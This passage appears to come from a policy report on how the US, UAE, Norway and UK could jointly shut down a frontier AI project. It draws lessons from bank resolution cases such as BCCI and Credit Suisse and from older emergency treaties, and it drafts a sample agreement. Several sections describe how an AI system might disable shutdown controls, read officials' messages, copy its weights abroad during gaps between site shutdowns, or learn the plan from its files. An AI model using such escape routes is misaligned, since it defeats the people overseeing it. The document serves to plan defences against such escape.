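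The liquidators also accused the Bank of England and 22 of its current and former staff of acting in bad faith. They announced the lawsuit in 1993, and the trial began in January 2004, according to the Bank of England's *Judgment in BCCI liquidators case against the BoE*. The liquidators dropped the case in November 2005.

### How an AI project compares

Unlike BCCI, the hypothetical AI project has an obvious lead government, the United States. Luxembourg had only 2 percent of BCCI's business. A Chinese developer that rents most of its chips in Southeast Asia would be more like BCCI.

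The American, Emirati, Norwegian and British governments could still form a college to share what they know about the project. But BCCI's college met for three years without ending the fraud, partly because each country mainly protected itself. The Federal Reserve, which wasn't a member, was likewise willing to let BCCI survive elsewhere if it left the United States. An AI college would need one member with a duty to act. It would also need a power like section 41, which Britain used to get an authoritative report in about three months, though an AI emergency might not allow that much time.

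In 1991 Abu Dhabi owned BCCI, but regulators could close the bank's most important offices without Abu Dhabi's consent because those offices were in other countries. In the AI example, some of the machines are in the Emirates, so the other governments would need people there to help with the shutdown and couldn't keep it secret from them. They could tell only a few Emirati leaders, shortly before the shutdown began, but those leaders might again have a financial stake in the company.

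If Washington, London and Oslo acted first and told Abu Dhabi afterward, they would repeat the approach of 1991. They could stop most of the project, but they might lose access to the weights and logs at the Emirati site, just as the Federal Reserve lost access to BCCI's files. They would need a strong reason to accept that risk, such as evidence that a warning to Abu Dhabi would reach the AI system.

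BCCI's offices and payments followed the business day, so the Basel Committee could recommend closing a bank at night or on a weekend. An AI data center runs at all hours, and someone could send the weights abroad during any gap between shutdowns at different sites. Officials at every site would therefore need to act at the same moment, even if it was 3 a.m. for some of them.

The biggest difference between closing a bank and shutting down an AI project is that governments can freeze a bank through records. BCCI's money consisted largely of entries in accounts, including accounts at other banks. Once those banks learned of the closure, they could refuse BCCI's payment instructions without anyone entering a BCCI office. A court order alone doesn't stop an AI chip. A copy of an AI's weights also works as well as the original, whereas copying a page of BCCI's accounts wouldn't have created a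 second set of deposits.

An AI project can restart after a false alarm, but a bank rarely survives a public accusation of fraud, even if the first court order is temporary. By October 1991, BCCI's main shareholders saw little prospect of restructuring it. A promise that a shutdown will be short is therefore more believable for an AI project than it would have been for BCCI.

Governments would still have to check that foreign law doesn't make the stop permanent. The BIS study warned that one country's temporary measure could automatically trigger liquidation in another. For an AI project, a three-day shutdown order in the United States might allow a landlord in Norway to end a lease or a lender to demand repayment. The host governments could prevent this by agreeing in advance that an emergency stop doesn't count as a breach of contract.

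## Is the winding down of global banks a usable model?

The winding down of global banks is a partly usable model. Since the 2008 financial crisis, governments have prepared to take over a failing global bank in a single weekend, with one country in charge and the others ready to support it. The governments hosting an AI project could copy much of this preparation. But bank authorities want to keep a bank's services running, whereas an AI shutdown would stop the project's services. Also, in the first serious test on a global bank, the home government chose not to use the plan it had ready.

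In a process called resolution, a public authority takes control of a failing bank and makes its shareholders and lenders bear the losses. The authority also keeps vital services running, such as payments and access to deposits.

### What went wrong in 2008

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, consisted of 2,985 legal entities in about 50 countries. Its parent company in New York managed the group's cash. When the parent filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, Lehman's London investment firm lost its source of cash and failed too. The American brokerage stayed open a little longer because the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent to it, and Barclays bought parts of it.

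Separate insolvency proceedings followed in at least eleven places. Each administrator owed a duty to the local company's creditors, and so had a reason to keep any assets within reach. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) calls the coordination among the administrators "limited, at best". Poor coordination can harm customers, as it did when the Icelandic bank Kaupthing failed. Britain closed Kaupthing's British bank on October 8, a day before Iceland took over the parent. That left more than £590 million belonging to Kaupthing's Isle of Man bank frozen in Britain.

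On September 28, 2008, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to jointly rescue Fortis, a Belgian and Dutch bank and insurer, by investing €11.2 billion in it. Within a week the Dutch government had instead bought Fortis's Dutch businesses, and Belgium had taken over nearly all of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75 percent of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors had shared information for years, but they disagreed about what it meant and how urgent the problem was. In December a Brussels court suspended the sale to BNP because Fortis's shareholders hadn't voted on it, and the sale didn't close until May 2009.

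A bank that operates in several countries doesn't always split this way. Belgium, France and Luxembourg kept another bank, Dexia, together by guaranteeing its borrowing in agreed shares of 60.5, 36.5 and 3 percent, based roughly on who owned it.

When each country seizes its own part of a failing bank, the bank loses value. Separate national action would hinder an AI shutdown less, because each country has to stop its own part anyway. After the shutdown, governments would face the same coordination problem as in Lehman's collapse, because they would want one another's logs and have to decide who could hold the model weights.

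### How the Key Attributes work

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, adopted a standard called the Key Attributes in October 2011. According to the FSB (2014), the aim is an orderly resolution that doesn't expose taxpayers to losses. The standard isn't legally binding, so each country has to write the powers into its own law. The powers include replacing a bank's managers, moving its business to a temporary "bridge bank", briefly preventing its business partners from canceling contracts, and turning its debt into shares. The authority using them shouldn't need the consent of the bank or its shareholders, which addresses the problem that held up the Fortis sale.

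For each global bank, the authority in its home country leads a crisis management group with the most important host authorities. They sign a cooperation agreement that sets out each member's role and the information they will share. They also write a resolution plan for that bank and check whether it would work. Foreign authorities prepare to recognize the home authority's order where their own law requires it.

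The plan also has to specify where authorities will intervene. With a single point of entry, the home authority acts on the parent company, and the foreign subsidiaries stay open. With multiple points of entry, several authorities each resolve the part of the group in their own region. The second method suits banks such as Santander, whose foreign subsidiaries largely fund themselves.

These arrangements don't assume that governments will be generous to one another. In its report, the Basel Committee expected each country to put its own taxpayers first in a crisis and considered a binding international agreement on sharing the costs unlikely. It therefore recommended helping countries coordinate while preparing for each to protect its own part of a bank.

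### Credit Suisse had a plan

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had suffered years of scandals and losses. In October 2022, a journalist's tweet started rumors about its collapse, and customers soon withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs (roughly the same in dollars).

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, began drafting a resolution order that month. In November it practiced valuing the bank with the American and British authorities, using real data. It also showed foreign authorities English translations of the German legal documents as it drafted them. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review of the case, found that the time FINMA needed to carry out a resolution fell from between 7 and 10 days to 5 days.

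Credit Suisse's final crisis began on Wednesday, March 15, 2023. By Saturday evening, an order to restructure the bank was ready to sign, according to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). The order would have wiped out the shareholders and turned the bank's loss-absorbing bonds into shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday with far more capital than the rules required. The foreign authorities involved told the Financial Stability Board that they had been ready to support the order.

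On Sunday, Switzerland instead announced a merger with UBS, its largest bank. The government used emergency powers to bypass both banks' shareholders. It promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and guaranteed a central bank loan of up to 100 billion. Parliament approved the guarantees a little over four days after the first crisis meeting, about as long as Western governments took to freeze Russia's reserves.

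### Why Switzerland didn't use it

Swiss officials feared that converting over 50 billion francs of debt would spread panic, because several American banks had failed days earlier. They also weren't sure that customers would return to a bank that had more capital but still stood alone. They weren't sure the conversion would go smoothly either, partly because US investors held many of the bonds and the American securities regulator couldn't confirm in advance that the conversion was exempt from its registration rules. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, also said she wasn't willing to let Switzerland experiment as the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

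The FSB review quotes a Swiss expert group that interviewed foreign authorities and private institutions. Most of those interviewed considered a global financial crisis much less likely than the Swiss finance ministry and central bank did.

The parliamentary inquiry also found that Switzerland had no standing arrangement for state-backed emergency loans to a bank in resolution, although the FSB had recommended one in 2016. Because officials already had a draft, the government was able to create one by decree on March 16, about 31 hours after the first crisis meeting.

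The people who would have to approve the plan had also not been fully briefed on it. In late 2022 the previous finance minister briefed the cabinet only orally, for fear of leaks, and canceled a special meeting about the bank. When he left office at the end of the year, he told Keller-Sutter that the bank was stable. The full cabinet did not hear what each option would cost until March 18, the day before the decision. Secrecy could leave decision-makers just as poorly informed in an AI emergency, when officials might also worry that the system was reading their messages.

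The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because it gave Switzerland a workable alternative, while critics concluded that the framework was unworkable. The FSB was judging its own standard, so its conclusion should be treated with some caution, but the evidence suggests that the international part was ready. No host country blocked the resolution, which didn't happen because the Swiss government preferred another option. A plan for an AI shutdown could fail in the same way if an American president didn't want to be the first to use it.

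Even so, the unused plan probably helped the negotiations. Credit Suisse rejected UBS's terms on Saturday night. On Sunday morning, officials told its chairman that without a deal the bank would have to be liquidated, and suggested that the price could rise. The banks agreed that afternoon. An AI developer might similarly accept inspectors or halt one model if it knew a plan for a full shutdown was ready.

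### Reforms by late 2026

In August 2026, the Swiss government began consulting on stricter resolution plans, wider access to central bank loans and new powers for the financial regulator FINMA, including fines, according to the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026).

A separate bill would make UBS hold more capital against its foreign subsidiaries. The government wanted them fully backed, but the upper house of parliament settled on 90 percent. A lower-house committee agreed by 13 votes to 12 on November 24, according to Reuters' *Schweizer Parlamentsausschuss fordert dickere UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026), and a full vote was due in December. Together with related rules, this would require about $18 billion of extra capital. UBS is studying whether to move its headquarters abroad. An AI developer could threaten to move if one country's shutdown rules cost much more than another's.

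### What an AI version would look like

In their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The AI Power Paradox*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board". It would deal with threats from AI to global stability, somewhat as financial authorities deal with threats to the banking system. Their proposal concerns general oversight rather than winding down a particular developer.

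The table applies the parts of bank resolution to the hypothetical project, which has sites in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and the United Kingdom.

| Bank resolution | AI shutdown |
|---|---|
| Lead home authority | One named American agency |
| Crisis management group | That agency, an authority from each host that can order a shutdown, and the American and British AI institutes |
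| Cooperation agreement | Rules on who receives which logs, and how quickly |
| Resolution plan | A shutdown plan for each site |
| Recognition of foreign orders | Hosts act on the lead agency's finding for a few days while their own experts check it |
| One point of entry or several | An order to the developer, with officials at every site in case it fails |
| Limits on canceling contracts | Landlords, lenders and suppliers can't treat the shutdown as a breach |
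| Debt that absorbs losses | Money the developer sets aside to compensate hosts and customers for a mistaken shutdown |

The United States would lead because the developer and most of the machines are there, though American law doesn't yet name an agency to do so. If the developer were Chinese, China would lead, and the group would include the Southeast Asian countries where the developer rents chips.

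The members of an AI shutdown group should join before an emergency. The American securities regulator received an invitation to the Credit Suisse group only in November 2022, and joining took some time because its commissioners had to approve the terms. An AI group should therefore find out early whose approval each step needs. It should also have contacts in countries outside the group where someone might send the weights.

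A single order to the developer is the quickest method if the company obeys and its controls work. But the group couldn't rely on it, because an AI system might have disabled those controls. Officials at the Norwegian site would need their own plan, containing at least:

- a map of the project's machines and of other customers' machines in the building
- the names of staff who can switch them off at any hour, and of outside technicians who could replace them
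- the order in which to cut the network, stop the programs and shut off the power, including the generators
- every place in the building where weights or logs are stored
- a draft order under Norwegian law, with an English translation
- a way to confirm from outside the operator's systems that the machines are off

The group could then rehearse the plan, much as FINMA practiced its valuation. Actually stopping each site for one hour would reveal problems that a discussion would not.

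### Essential services, weights and restart

Banks must identify the services that have to continue in a crisis. The FSB's *Guidance on arrangements to support operational continuity in resolution* (2024) includes a note on digital services that several parts of a financial group share. An AI developer could likewise list the customers who would suffer serious harm within days if its models stopped. Each customer would need a substitute that doesn't run on the project's machines.

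| Service that uses the model | Possible substitute |
|---|---|
| Hospital records and scheduling | Another developer's model, tested in advance, or extra staff |
| Defense against hackers | Another developer's model, with first claim on spare chips |
| Planning at an oil company | The company's own software, or a delay |
| Monitoring of the developer's own AI agents | Separate tools that keep working after the model stops |

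Other developers probably wouldn't have enough spare chips to replace a 2,000 MW project overnight, so governments would have to decide which customers to serve first. The closest equivalent to a bridge bank would be to run another developer's model on some of the stopped machines. That would help hospitals, but inspectors would have to check those machines first, and it would be harder to tell whether the site had really stopped.

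Each host could guard the drives at its own site, while the American agency held the key to decrypt them. The Emirates then couldn't secretly run the model, and the United States couldn't restart the Emirati site alone. The United States could still restart the American sites, so the other hosts would want inspectors there too. The agreement should guarantee every member access to the logs, because a host that felt mistreated might withhold them, as Abu Dhabi did with BCCI's files.

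Restarting the project is harder to organize. If all sites had to restart together with every government's agreement, Norway, with only a twentieth of the project on its territory, could keep the American machines off indefinitely. The United States would be very unlikely to accept that. A more realistic rule would set an earliest restart date for all sites, after which each government could decide about its own. Each host would know that no other site could take over its work before that date, and no host could veto another's restart.

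### Where the comparison breaks down

The main objection is that bank resolution aims to keep services running, while an AI shutdown aims to end them. A bank authority can promise customers that they will have their money the next business day, so the public has less reason to fear a resolution. An AI authority would have to tell customers that their service was gone. Resolution is therefore a good model for organizing the governments, but it is a poor guide to how politically difficult the decision would be.

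Bank supervisors also have much better access to banks than the AI institutes have to AI developers. FINMA carried out inspections and stress tests at Credit Suisse for years. From June 2022, Switzerland's central bank checked the bank's available cash every day, and from August FINMA spoke with its top executives every week. The AI institutes mostly test models at intervals, with the developers' permission. Without a right to continuous access, an AI crisis group with a detailed plan might have no way to know when to use it.

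A coordinated AI shutdown would also lack a clear measure of when a system has become too dangerous to run. A bank, by contrast, can't go on if it can't pay what it owes, and FINMA judged that Credit Suisse had reached this point on March 19.

A bank can resist officials, as an AI developer could. Credit Suisse's leaders had "defied numerous interventions by FINMA" in the years before the collapse, according to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024), and FINMA had to repeat some demands for several years. But the bank couldn't survive without the central bank's loans, which gave officials a strong hold over it at the end. A data center with its own generators needs no such help from day to day. The AI system itself could also resist being shut down, a problem officials didn't face with the bank's computers.

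Finally, officials can deal with a failing bank while markets are closed. Swiss officials had until the markets opened on Monday, and even after months of work they needed five days' notice to carry out a resolution. An AI system could cause serious harm within hours, on any day of the week, so the governments would need to finish nearly all the work in advance, leaving only the evidence to examine and the orders to sign.

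## Could a shutdown be agreed in advance?

Governments could settle almost everything about a shutdown in advance except whether a particular system is dangerous enough to stop. They could agree on who may ask for a shutdown, how long the others have to object, who checks the machines and when the project may restart. No agreement known to be in force in December 2026 sets such rules for AI. Four older agreements, on nuclear accidents, epidemics, oil shortages and suspicious ships, show which of these rules governments accept and which they use.

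| | Nuclear accidents (1986) | Epidemics (2005 rules) | Oil shortages (1974) | Ship boarding (from 2004) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Radiation that could matter to another state's safety | "Yes" to two of four questions about an outbreak | Loss of 7 percent of oil supply | Suspicion of an illegal weapons cargo |
| Who decides | The state with the accident | That state reports; the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an emergency | The agency's staff, unless members vote to block | The United States asks; the flag state can refuse |
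| Duty | Warn other states | Report; further advice isn't binding | Use less oil and share it | Allow the search |
| Time limit | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess, 24 to report | About 8 days to decide, 15 to act | 2 or 4 hours in the best-known agreements |
| Verification | None | WHO can question the state and use other reports | Members and oil companies supply data | The search itself |
| End | Not covered | Advice lapses after three months | When supply recovers | The flag state decides what happens to the ship |

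### Nuclear accidents

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of April 28, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. Governments then negotiated a convention on early warning within months, and it took effect on October 27 (International Atomic Energy Agency circular, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986).

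The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) has a vague trigger for reporting. Article 1 covers radioactive releases that cross or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. It sets no numerical threshold, so the state where the accident happens judges for itself whether it has to report.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report the release even if the ruthenium was its own. An AI agreement that also exempted harmless incidents would let the developer's home state decide that an incident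 was too small to report.

### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations have a more precise trigger. A government must report an outbreak to the WHO if at least two of these are true: it is serious, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to limits on travel or trade. The WHO can also act on news from other sources and ask the government to respond within 24 hours.

When COVID-19 appeared, each step toward declaring an emergency took longer than it should have. The WHO's China office found a public notice from Wuhan on December 31, 2019. The WHO asked for details on January 1 and got a reply on January 3. Its emergency committee met on January 22 and 23 but split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The WHO declared one on January 30, by which time confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to about 7,800. An independent panel later concluded that the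 WHO could have declared the emergency by January 22.

Even then, the declaration obliged nobody to act. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the global response as improvised and attributes this to disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts and the WHO's lack of enforcement powers.

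Honest reporting can also hurt the country that does it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government hosting a data center might likewise hesitate to report an incident if it expected developers to take their business elsewhere.

WHO members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. They added a higher level of alert, a "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. The WHO's advice remains voluntary. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. A government was bound automatically unless it rejected them in time, and the United States did reject them.

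### Oil shortages

Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after an Arab oil embargo. If its members as a group lose 7 percent of their oil supply, they must reduce consumption and share what remains. The agency's staff determine whether this has happened. The members' representatives then have about eight days to review the finding, and the measures go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop them.

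The IEA has never activated this system for the whole group. The Iranian revolution of 1979 reduced members' supply by less than 7 percent, but the price of oil more than doubled. Sweden said its own losses had passed the limit and asked for help under the sharing rules, but the other members handled the request informally.

Members have instead released emergency stocks by agreement, in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022. In March 2026, after the Iran war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, they agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest amount so far. They acted fastest in 1991, when they approved a plan on January 11, six days before the American-led attack on Iraqi forces began, and activated it within a day of the first strikes. The numerical trigger had little practical effect, but the stocks, the data and the habit of planning together were useful every time.

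### Suspicious ships

A warship normally needs the flag state's permission to search a foreign merchant ship at sea. Since 2004, the United States has signed agreements with eleven flag states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, to get that permission faster when it suspects a ship of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related equipment.

Under the Liberian agreement, American officials send a request, and Liberia can agree, refuse, ask for more information or search the ship itself. If it doesn't answer within two hours of acknowledging the request, it is deemed to have consented, and the Americans can board. The Marshall Islands have four hours to answer. Liberia still has the first claim to prosecute the crew or seize the cargo.

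There is little public evidence of how often the United States has used these agreements. In 2011, an American destroyer followed the *Light*, a Belize-flagged ship suspected of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar. Belize permitted a search, but the captain refused to let the Americans board. They didn't force their way on, and the ship returned to North Korea. A government's consent is therefore of limited use if the people who control the ship, or the data center, won't cooperate.

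### What deemed consent and numerical triggers cost

Deemed consent saves time because a busy or divided government no longer delays everyone else. In the earlier example, four governments each take two days on average, and the last one acts after 4.2 days. If silence for six hours counts as consent, every site stops within six hours unless its host objects.

But only 12 percent of these governments would have reached a decision by then. In the other cases, the machines would stop before the government had decided, which is a loss of sovereignty. An undecided host might object just to gain time.

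Under some ship-boarding agreements, American sailors may search a ship they can already reach if its flag state doesn't answer their request by a deadline. A host country is unlikely to let foreign officers into a data center, so its own law must require the operator to switch off the machines if the government hasn't answered a shutdown request in time.

A numerical trigger also saves time, because governments don't have to argue about what the evidence means. But it can miss a danger that the number doesn't measure, as in 1979, or cause false alarms. If governments monitored five developers, and each had a 10 percent chance per year of setting off the trigger by mistake, there would be at least one false alarm in 41 percent of years. At the revenue rate given earlier, stopping a 2,000 MW project for three days would cost about $0.4 billion.

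Requiring two independent measures to agree would cut this to about 5 percent of years. But if each measure caught 90 percent of real emergencies, the two together would catch only 81 percent.

### Proposals for AI

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses the amount of computation in a training run as its trigger. The paper argues against relying on tests for dangerous abilities, because a test can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to look for. It mentions 10²⁵ calculations per run as a possible starting limit. An expert panel could lower the limit when a new model matched an older one's test results with less computation.

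Running at 40 percent of their top speed, the chips at Colossus 2 could pass that limit in under five hours, so any frontier training run would cross it. The limit therefore suits a pause that applies to everyone, but it can't be used to identify the one project that has become dangerous, and it wouldn't stop a finished model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach that limit, at the same 40 percent efficiency. The draft would cover a developer's sites in every member state, but as part of a permanent halt led by the United States and China, not as a procedure for stopping one company within hours.

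Wilkinson and colleagues suggest preparing treaty texts that governments can adopt quickly after a disaster. These texts would fix the main duties, but the details could vary with the crisis. Their example is a 2016 agreement to phase down HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. That agreement built on a draft that had existed for years. They also propose "red lines" that would activate emergency powers automatically, "kill switches" in AI systems, private channels between governments, and international response teams from the national AI institutes.

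These measures could cover one developer's sites in several countries, but the paper contains no treaty text and is mostly about creating better rules after a crisis. According to the paper, governments would still need the political will to use a prepared agreement.

Countries may be able to negotiate an advance shutdown agreement in Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 countries to agree on an AI safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. Few people know what the pact would contain.

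### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents after their leaders met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)*, an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements. The wording is almost the same, except that the American statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or specifies what the two sides must tell each other.

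In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo said one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

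In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were establishing a direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called it "proposed" on November 12. A week later in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement from the talks.

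Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described regular talks between the US and Chinese militaries but slow progress on an agreement to prevent accidents. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the AI channel was working.

Even a working channel between the United States and China would only carry warnings. It could help if a Chinese developer had rented chips in Virginia, or American officials could use it to reassure Beijing that a sudden shutdown wasn't preparation for a cyberattack. It wouldn't include the Emirates, Norway or Britain, and it wouldn't require anyone to shut down machines.

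### Checking that the machines are off

A complete stop is easier to verify than a limit on what the machines do. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" for a site that keeps running. Inspectors check records of what each chip did, repeat some of the work in a data center that both sides trust, and calculate whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. Most methods like this need years of development. At a site that should be completely off, inspectors only need to look for any activity.

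Exceptions make an advance agreement harder. The hypothetical project's Norwegian site would have about 47,000 chips. If 5 percent stayed on for other customers, those chips could run about 300 hidden copies of the model at eight chips per copy. Inspectors would need to see what those chips were doing, or the operator would have to move the customers' work to another building before the shutdown.

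Inspectors can monitor only the machines they know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. These measures require no new technology and could reveal a hidden site or a hidden copy of the weights.

### A sample agreement

The United States, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and the United Kingdom could combine the most useful parts of the older agreements. The deadlines below are suggestions.

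| Clause | Rule | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | The agreement applies to any developer with machines in at least two of the four countries. It must keep a current list of its sites and operators. | Bank resolution plans |
| 2. Warning | The developer reports serious incidents to all four governments at once, at offices staffed day and night. | Nuclear convention, but with the duty on the company |
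| 3. Request | The home state, or two hosts together, can request a stop if a national AI institute has seen the logs and confirms that the system is attacking outsiders or that the developer can't stop it. The requesting states must stop their own sites too. | Health regulations |
| 4. Isolation | Every host cuts the site's outside links within an hour, for up to 24 hours. A cooperative developer sends its stop command first. | None |
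| 5. Shutdown | Each host has six hours to object in writing. If it doesn't, a standing order under its own law requires the operator to switch off the machines. | Ship boarding |
| 6. Length | The stop lasts 72 hours. Each host must expressly agree to any extension at its own site. | Health regulations |
| 7. Checks | Inspectors from another member visit every site, including the American ones, and all members can see the logs. | AI verification proposals |
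| 8. Restart | No site restarts early or takes over another's work. After the agreed date, each government decides about its own site. | None |
| 9. Mistakes | The requesting states publish their evidence within 90 days and pay the other hosts' losses if the alarm was false. | Compensation rules for ship boarding |

A host country's silence would count as consent to start the shutdown but not to extend it. Each host would therefore have a few days to examine the evidence without committing to a stop that might last months.

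The agreement would have done little while nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, though clause 2 might have led to an earlier warning. Clause 3 does not cover rapid self-improvement by a system that still obeys its developer. An agreed measure of automated research could trigger an urgent meeting, but no measure is yet reliable enough to trigger a shutdown.

### Would the four governments sign?

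Governments rarely bind themselves to a trigger they haven't seen working. Members of the International Energy Agency accepted a trigger for sharing oil in an emergency, but they kept the power to block it and then handled each crisis by agreement. The four host countries could test a shutdown trigger for a year without shutting down any data centers, recording each time it would have applied and whether a shutdown would have been justified.

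The right to object would also make the agreement easier to accept. The Emirates could lose about $40 million in revenue during a three-day stop, but they could refuse in the first six hours if they thought the request was a pretext. Isolation is the only step they would have to accept.

The United States might be harder to persuade. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and, according to VOA, rejects anything that would "stifle" the technology. He might accept an agreement with three friendly countries if he could still object to a shutdown in the United States. Even then, American officials would need a law that lets them carry out a shutdown there. If no government is ready to sign, officials could still finish the text of the agreement, as negotiators did with HFCs.

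### Would the plan warn its target?

The developer would have to know the rules, because it would help draw up the plans. An AI system could learn them too, from its training data or the company's files. The governments could keep the site plans and contact details secret, but they probably couldn't hide that isolation is the first step.

At the transfer speed used earlier, someone could send 13 copies of the weights in six hours, and two in the hour allowed for isolation. Carriers should therefore cut the links as soon as the request arrives, without telling the system's operators first unless the developer's help is needed. Regular unannounced drills would make it harder for the system to recognize a real emergency. But a system that expected a shutdown could copy itself before anyone requested one, and only good security beforehand would prevent that.

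### Could a government use it against a competitor?

An American administration could use a false emergency to punish a company it disliked, and a host country could try to delay a foreign developer while its own caught up. Clause 3 discourages such misuse by requiring the requesting states to stop their own sites too, and it requires an institute to confirm the facts. If the United States made the request, the other hosts might insist that the British institute confirm them.

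Having to pay for a false alarm would be a weaker deterrent, because three days of lost revenue at the foreign sites would come to about $80 million, which a large government could easily afford. The 72-hour limit matters more, since it would be hard to ruin a developer in three days if its rivals couldn't take over its chips and each extension needed the hosts' approval. An administration that wanted to hurt one company would still find it easier to issue another export order, which needs no foreign partner, published evidence or compensation.
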